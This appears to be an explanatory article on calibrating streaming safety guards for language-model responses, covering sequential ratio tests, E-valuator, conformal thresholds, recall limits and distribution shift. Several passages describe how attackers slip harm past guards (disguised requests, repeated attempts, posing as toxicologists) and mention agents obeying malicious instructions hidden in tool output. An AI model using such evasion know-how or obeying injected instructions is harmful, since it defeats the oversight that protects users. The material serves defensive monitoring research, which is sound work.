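Suppose a guard checks a response sentence by sentence. It flags 10% of the sentences in safe responses and 40% of those in harmful ones, independently of each other. A flag then multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a sentence without a flag multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The ratio starts at 1:

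| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged? | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ratio | 0.67 | 2.7 | 10.7 | 7.1 | 28.4 |

Wald's test has two boundaries. If α is the acceptable false alarm rate and β the acceptable miss rate, the upper boundary is about (1 − β)/α and the lower one about β/(1 − α). With α at 5% and β at 10%, the boundaries are 18 and 0.105, so the test would declare this response harmful at the fifth sentence. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

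The lower boundary is a problem for streaming moderation. After six sentences without a flag, the ratio would fall to 0.09, and the test would classify the response as safe and stop checking, even though the seventh sentence could begin a synthesis route. A streaming guard therefore has to drop the lower boundary and check the response to the end.

### Why the ratio has to reach 20

Without a lower boundary, triggering the alarm only when the ratio reaches 1/α keeps the false alarm rate at or below α for responses of any length. For a 5% target, this threshold is 20.

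To see why, imagine 1,000 safe responses, each starting with a ratio of 1. In a safe response, the next sentence leaves the ratio unchanged on average, since 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67 ≈ 1. The 1,000 ratios should therefore always add up to about 1,000, even if we freeze each one when it reaches 20. No ratio can be negative, so on average at most 50 can have reached 20. The argument also works for correlated scores, provided we account for the correlation when calculating the ratio.

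The bound limits the share of safe responses that the guard stops, not the share of alarms that are wrong. If one response in a thousand is harmful, a ratio of 20 puts the odds that this response is harmful at 20 to 999, which is a probability of about 2%, not 95%.

The simple ratio in the example also reacts slowly to late harm, because it assumes that a harmful response is harmful from the first sentence. At the start of a response, three flags in a row raise an alarm. After ten sentences without a flag, the ratio has fallen to 0.017, and an alarm takes six flags in a row. A ratio that allowed for harm that starts later would fall less during a harmless opening.

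### Estimating the ratio

Nobody knows the exact probabilities for a real guard's scores. *E-valuator*, which bounds false alarms for agents that work in steps, estimates the ratio from labelled examples. For each step t, its developers train a small classifier that reads all the scores so far and estimates g_t, the probability that the agent will succeed. (In moderation, a safe response takes the place of a successful run.) If π is the share of successful runs in the examples, the estimated ratio is

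M_t = (1 − g_t)/g_t × π/(1 − π).

With π at 80%, for example, M_t reaches 20 when the classifier considers failure 83% likely.

The 1/α rule is guaranteed only for the exact ratio. When *E-valuator* applied a slightly relaxed version of the rule to estimated ratios, the false alarm rate exceeded the target on four of six datasets. The paper therefore recommends choosing the boundary from data. It sets aside some successful runs, records the highest ratio each reaches, and places the boundary so that few of these maxima exceed it. The ratio then serves only as a score, so errors in estimating it can reduce recall but can't invalidate the bound.

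On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, this method caught 78% of the failed runs with a false alarm rate of 31%, within its target of 40%. Stopping whenever the original score fell below 40% caught 84% of the failed runs but also stopped 60% of the successful ones.

Scores that are accurate as probabilities can still lead to many false alarms, as an example from *E-valuator* shows. Of 10,000 runs, 9,900 have a 0.5% chance of success and 100 have a 50% chance, and the scores match these chances. A developer who hopes for a 1% false alarm rate stops every run whose chance of success is 1% or less. That stops about 50 of the roughly 100 successful runs, a false alarm rate of about 50%.

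### One threshold for the highest score

Schirmer and colleagues showed in July 2026 that a simpler method can do about as well. It uses the guard's scores directly and stops a response at the first score above a fixed threshold λ. They chose λ using conformal risk control, a general method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022).

The developer needs n safe calibration responses, meaning responses that people have checked and that the guard did not see in training. Let R(λ) be the share of them with at least one score above λ. The method chooses the lowest λ for which

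n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the target false alarm rate. (Schirmer and colleagues use scores for safety instead of harm, so their alarm sounds when the score falls below the threshold.)

If the threshold flags k of the n responses, the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε. With 999 safe responses and a target of 5%, k + 1 can be at most 50, so the threshold may flag at most 49 of them. The developer runs the guard over all 999, records the highest score in each, and sets λ to the 50th highest of these scores.

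The added 1 stands for the next response. If it comes from the same source as the other 999, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. The guard stops it only if it ranks among the top 50, which happens with a probability of 5%. This reasoning uses only the highest score from each response, so the length of the responses and the correlation between neighbouring scores don't matter.

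The same procedure works for other trigger rules if raising the threshold can never cause an alarm on a response that had none. For a rule that requires two flags in a row, the developer would take the lower score in each pair of neighbours and record the highest of these values. But the method can't limit the share of alarms that are wrong, because a higher threshold may remove proportionally more correct alarms than false ones and so raise that share. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when raising the threshold can increase the error, the error can exceed its target by almost any amount.

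Coarse scores leave part of the permitted false alarms unused. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, asked GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing, and it gave only ten different values. The threshold calibrated for a 1% false alarm rate could only move between those values. It stopped 0.1% of legitimate emails and caught 56% of the phishing and spam in the test set, while an ordinary threshold caught 89% and stopped 1.5% of legitimate emails. Averaging three answers per email gave 105 different values and raised the calibrated threshold's recall to 73%, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. A guard that writes a verdict such as "safe" or "uncertain" could have the same problem, unless the developer can read the probability the guard assigns to that word.

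### On average or with high probability

The 5% false alarm rate in the example is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. One set of 999 responses may happen to contain few difficult ones, which makes the threshold too low. If the guard's scores are fine-grained, about 95% of calibration sets of this size lead to an actual false alarm rate between 3.7% and 6.4%, and almost half lead to a rate above 5%.

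A developer who wants more certainty can require the true rate to stay within the target for, say, 95% of calibration sets. An exact binomial calculation then allows only 38 of the 999 responses to exceed the threshold, instead of 49. The guard will stop fewer safe responses but miss more harmful ones. Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions, and *E-valuator*'s data-driven boundary offers the stricter guarantee.

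Low targets require many more safe responses, especially with the stronger guarantee. These are the smallest samples that allow any alarm at all:

| Target false alarm rate | Guarantee on average | Guarantee with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

At these minimum sample sizes, the threshold has to be the highest score in any of the sampled safe responses, so one unusual response can make the guard nearly useless. With fewer responses, the only valid choice is never to raise an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, had 23 independent safe cases for one test of activation probes on web agents. That was too few even for a 10% target, so the monitor never raised an alarm, and Gao rightly did not report its zero false alarm rate as a success.

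The examples must also be independent. A developer learns much less about the range of safe responses from ten answers to the same question than from answers to ten different questions.

### The experiments of July 2026

Schirmer and colleagues compared the simple threshold with two versions of E-valuator, one with the 1/α boundary and one with the boundary chosen from data. All the monitors received the same scores. The tests covered three kinds of text:

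| Data | One step | Source of the scores | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | a step of a solution | a model trained to check mathematical reasoning | a wrong final answer |
| FineHarm | a token | SCM-1.5B, trained on FineHarm | a harmful response |
| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations | a turn in a conversation | Llama Guard | a successful attack, as rated by people |

The solutions in the mathematics test came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and a Mistral model, which solved 26%. All the monitors kept false alarms within their targets except E-valuator with the 1/α boundary, which exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, again because the ratio was only an estimate.

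With the same kind of guarantee, the simple threshold and E-valuator caught about the same number of wrong math solutions. E-valuator's data-driven version had the highest recall on the red-teaming conversations, and the simple threshold had the highest on FineHarm. The threshold raised its alarms earlier in all three tests. In the math test, it raised them about halfway through the solution.

This delay counts only the unsafe sequences a monitor caught. A monitor that also catches some difficult cases, near the end of the sequence, gets a worse average even if it is just as fast on the easy ones. This could explain part of the threshold's lead, particularly on the red-teaming data, where E-valuator caught more. Comparing delays on the sequences both methods caught would show whether it does. Schirmer and colleagues also measured delay from the start of the sequence, so the results don't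 show how many alarms came before the onset.

*E-valuator* had found the opposite. In its tests, a single threshold with a high-probability guarantee did worse and usually reacted later. On HotpotQA, the threshold caught 36% of failed runs, less than half as many as E-valuator, and took 4.3 steps on average instead of 3.2. The results may disagree because the scores differed in quality. The scores in *E-valuator*'s tests were weak, ranking a random successful run above a random failed one only 59% to 70% of the time, and combining several weak scores can help. A good guard's latest score is based on the whole prefix, so it may already contain most of what the earlier scores could add.

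The simple threshold is also more practical for token-by-token moderation, because E-valuator trains a separate classifier for each step. That is manageable for an agent that takes ten steps, but a 1,000-token response would need 1,000 classifiers, and few calibration responses would be long enough to train the last ones.

### A bound on false alarms says nothing about recall

The choice of guard mattered more than the choice of trigger rule. Recall was close to 100% on FineHarm, which resembles SCM's training data, but stayed below 80% on the red-teaming conversations. In another test, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics checker with the generator's own probability for its least likely token in each step, which requires no separate model. With a false-alarm target of about 30%, recall fell from over 90% to around 50%.

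The targets in that test ranged from 5% to 50%, far above what a general chat service could accept. At low false alarm rates, even a guard that ranks responses well can have poor recall. Gao studied a probe that predicts whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe ranked a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one 92% of the time. But with a threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The highest scores among safe cases determine the threshold, and readers can infer very little about those scores from the 92% figure.

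A developer can instead limit how often harmful responses are missed, by calibrating on harmful responses and choosing the highest threshold that keeps misses within a target rate. Schirmer and colleagues did this for mathematics and met the target, but with many false alarms when the target was strict. A single threshold can guarantee limits on both misses and false alarms only if the guard separates harmful from safe responses well enough.

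*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds the risk of the text that the user receives. The system checks each claim as the model writes it, and goes back and tries again if the guard flags the claim. However, the paper defines risk by the guard's own score, so a harmful answer that the guard scores as safe also counts as safe under the guarantee.

### When live traffic differs from the calibration data

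All the calibrated thresholds depend on live responses coming from the same source as the calibration responses. The formal condition is called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new responses together would not change their joint probabilities. A chat service violates it whenever its users, model or rules change. For example, a homework assistant that becomes popular with nurses will write more safe answers about overdoses, and a threshold calibrated on essays and algebra will stop too many of them.

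Bista and colleagues limit how far a change in safe traffic can raise the false alarm rate. If the target rate is ε and the total variation distance between the old and new safe traffic is d, the false alarm rate can be at most ε + d. This distance is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of texts. With a 1% target, a distance of 5% would allow a rate of up to 6%. The limit is hard to use because nobody knows d for live traffic, but it shows that a small change in traffic can multiply a 1% rate several times, though it would hardly affect a 30% rate.

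Their test on emails had a milder result. They calibrated a classifier with a target of stopping 1% of legitimate emails from Enron, the energy company, and it stopped 2.1% of the legitimate emails in another collection. In Gao's test of hidden instructions, thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave rates of 19% and 20%.

An attacker who disguises a harmful request lowers the guard's recall but does not directly change how often it stops safe responses, so the bound on false alarms can hold even if the guard misses every attack. An increase in attacks can still raise false alarms indirectly, because the model refuses many of the harmful requests, and guards that rely on the prompt often stop these safe refusals by mistake.

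A bound on missed harm is much easier to break, since it applies to attacks like those in the calibration data and an attacker can look for new ones. Even without a new method, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting a harmful response through within 14 attempts if the guard misses 5% of such responses and each attempt is independent.

### Who bears the false alarms

The guarantee is also an average over all safe responses, so it doesn't protect any particular group of users. If toxicologists receive 1% of a service's safe responses, the guard could stop every one of them and still meet a 5% target. A service could calibrate a separate threshold for each field, but it would need enough safe examples from each, and an attacker could pretend to be a toxicologist to get a more lenient threshold.

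False alarms add up over a conversation, so a company that wants to limit interrupted conversations should calibrate on the highest score in each conversation.

### Recalibrating, reweighting and watching for change

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate regularly. Bista and colleagues advise recalibrating after any change to the scoring model or its prompt, with at least 1,000 fresh legitimate examples. A company should also recalibrate when it replaces the generating model, since the new model will write different safe responses.

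Live traffic is a convenient source of new examples, but it becomes biased once the guard starts stopping responses, because nobody can confirm that a response with no ending would have been safe. If a company uses only completed responses to recalibrate the guard to stop 5% of safe responses, the new threshold will stop 5% of those that got past the old one, bringing the total to almost 10% of all safe responses. Another round would bring it to 14%. To avoid this, the company could let the model finish a random sample of responses after an alarm, without showing them to the user, and have people label them.

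Reweighting can help when the mix of topics changes but the responses within each topic don't. If medical answers grow from 5% to 10% of safe traffic, each medical example in the calibration set should count twice and every other example about 0.95 times. For less obvious changes, a classifier can estimate the weights by learning to tell old text from new.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that this reweighting often fails without warning. For three of four safety classifiers, old and new text were so easy to tell apart that every calibration example received the same minimum weight, which amounts to no reweighting. Compressing the data to 32 dimensions first helped with changes over time, raising the share of cases in which the set of plausible labels included the right one by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and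 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test whether this remedy works for other kinds of change, and the estimated weights carry no formal guarantee.

Another approach is to watch for a change and recalibrate when one appears. According to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, such an alarm could also trigger an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. Leong compared the latest 100 scores with a fixed reference sample and detected 87% of the changes, on average about 40 prompts after they began. But most of these changes replaced harmless prompts with mainly harmful ones, which is much easier to detect than a change from students to nurses. On ordinary mixed traffic, the detector raised 5.4 times as many false alarms as intended until Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic.

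*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) applies the idea behind the 1/α boundary to the whole stream of traffic. The monitor bets that each new text will differ from the calibration set, and raises an alarm when its accumulated winnings cross a threshold. If nothing has changed, the winnings should not grow on average.

A change in the texts doesn't always make a guard less accurate, so some human labels are still useful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few of them with automated judgments to track a model's actual error rate. In a question-answering test with a gradual change, the error rate passed its limit at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and the comparison method did so at 530.
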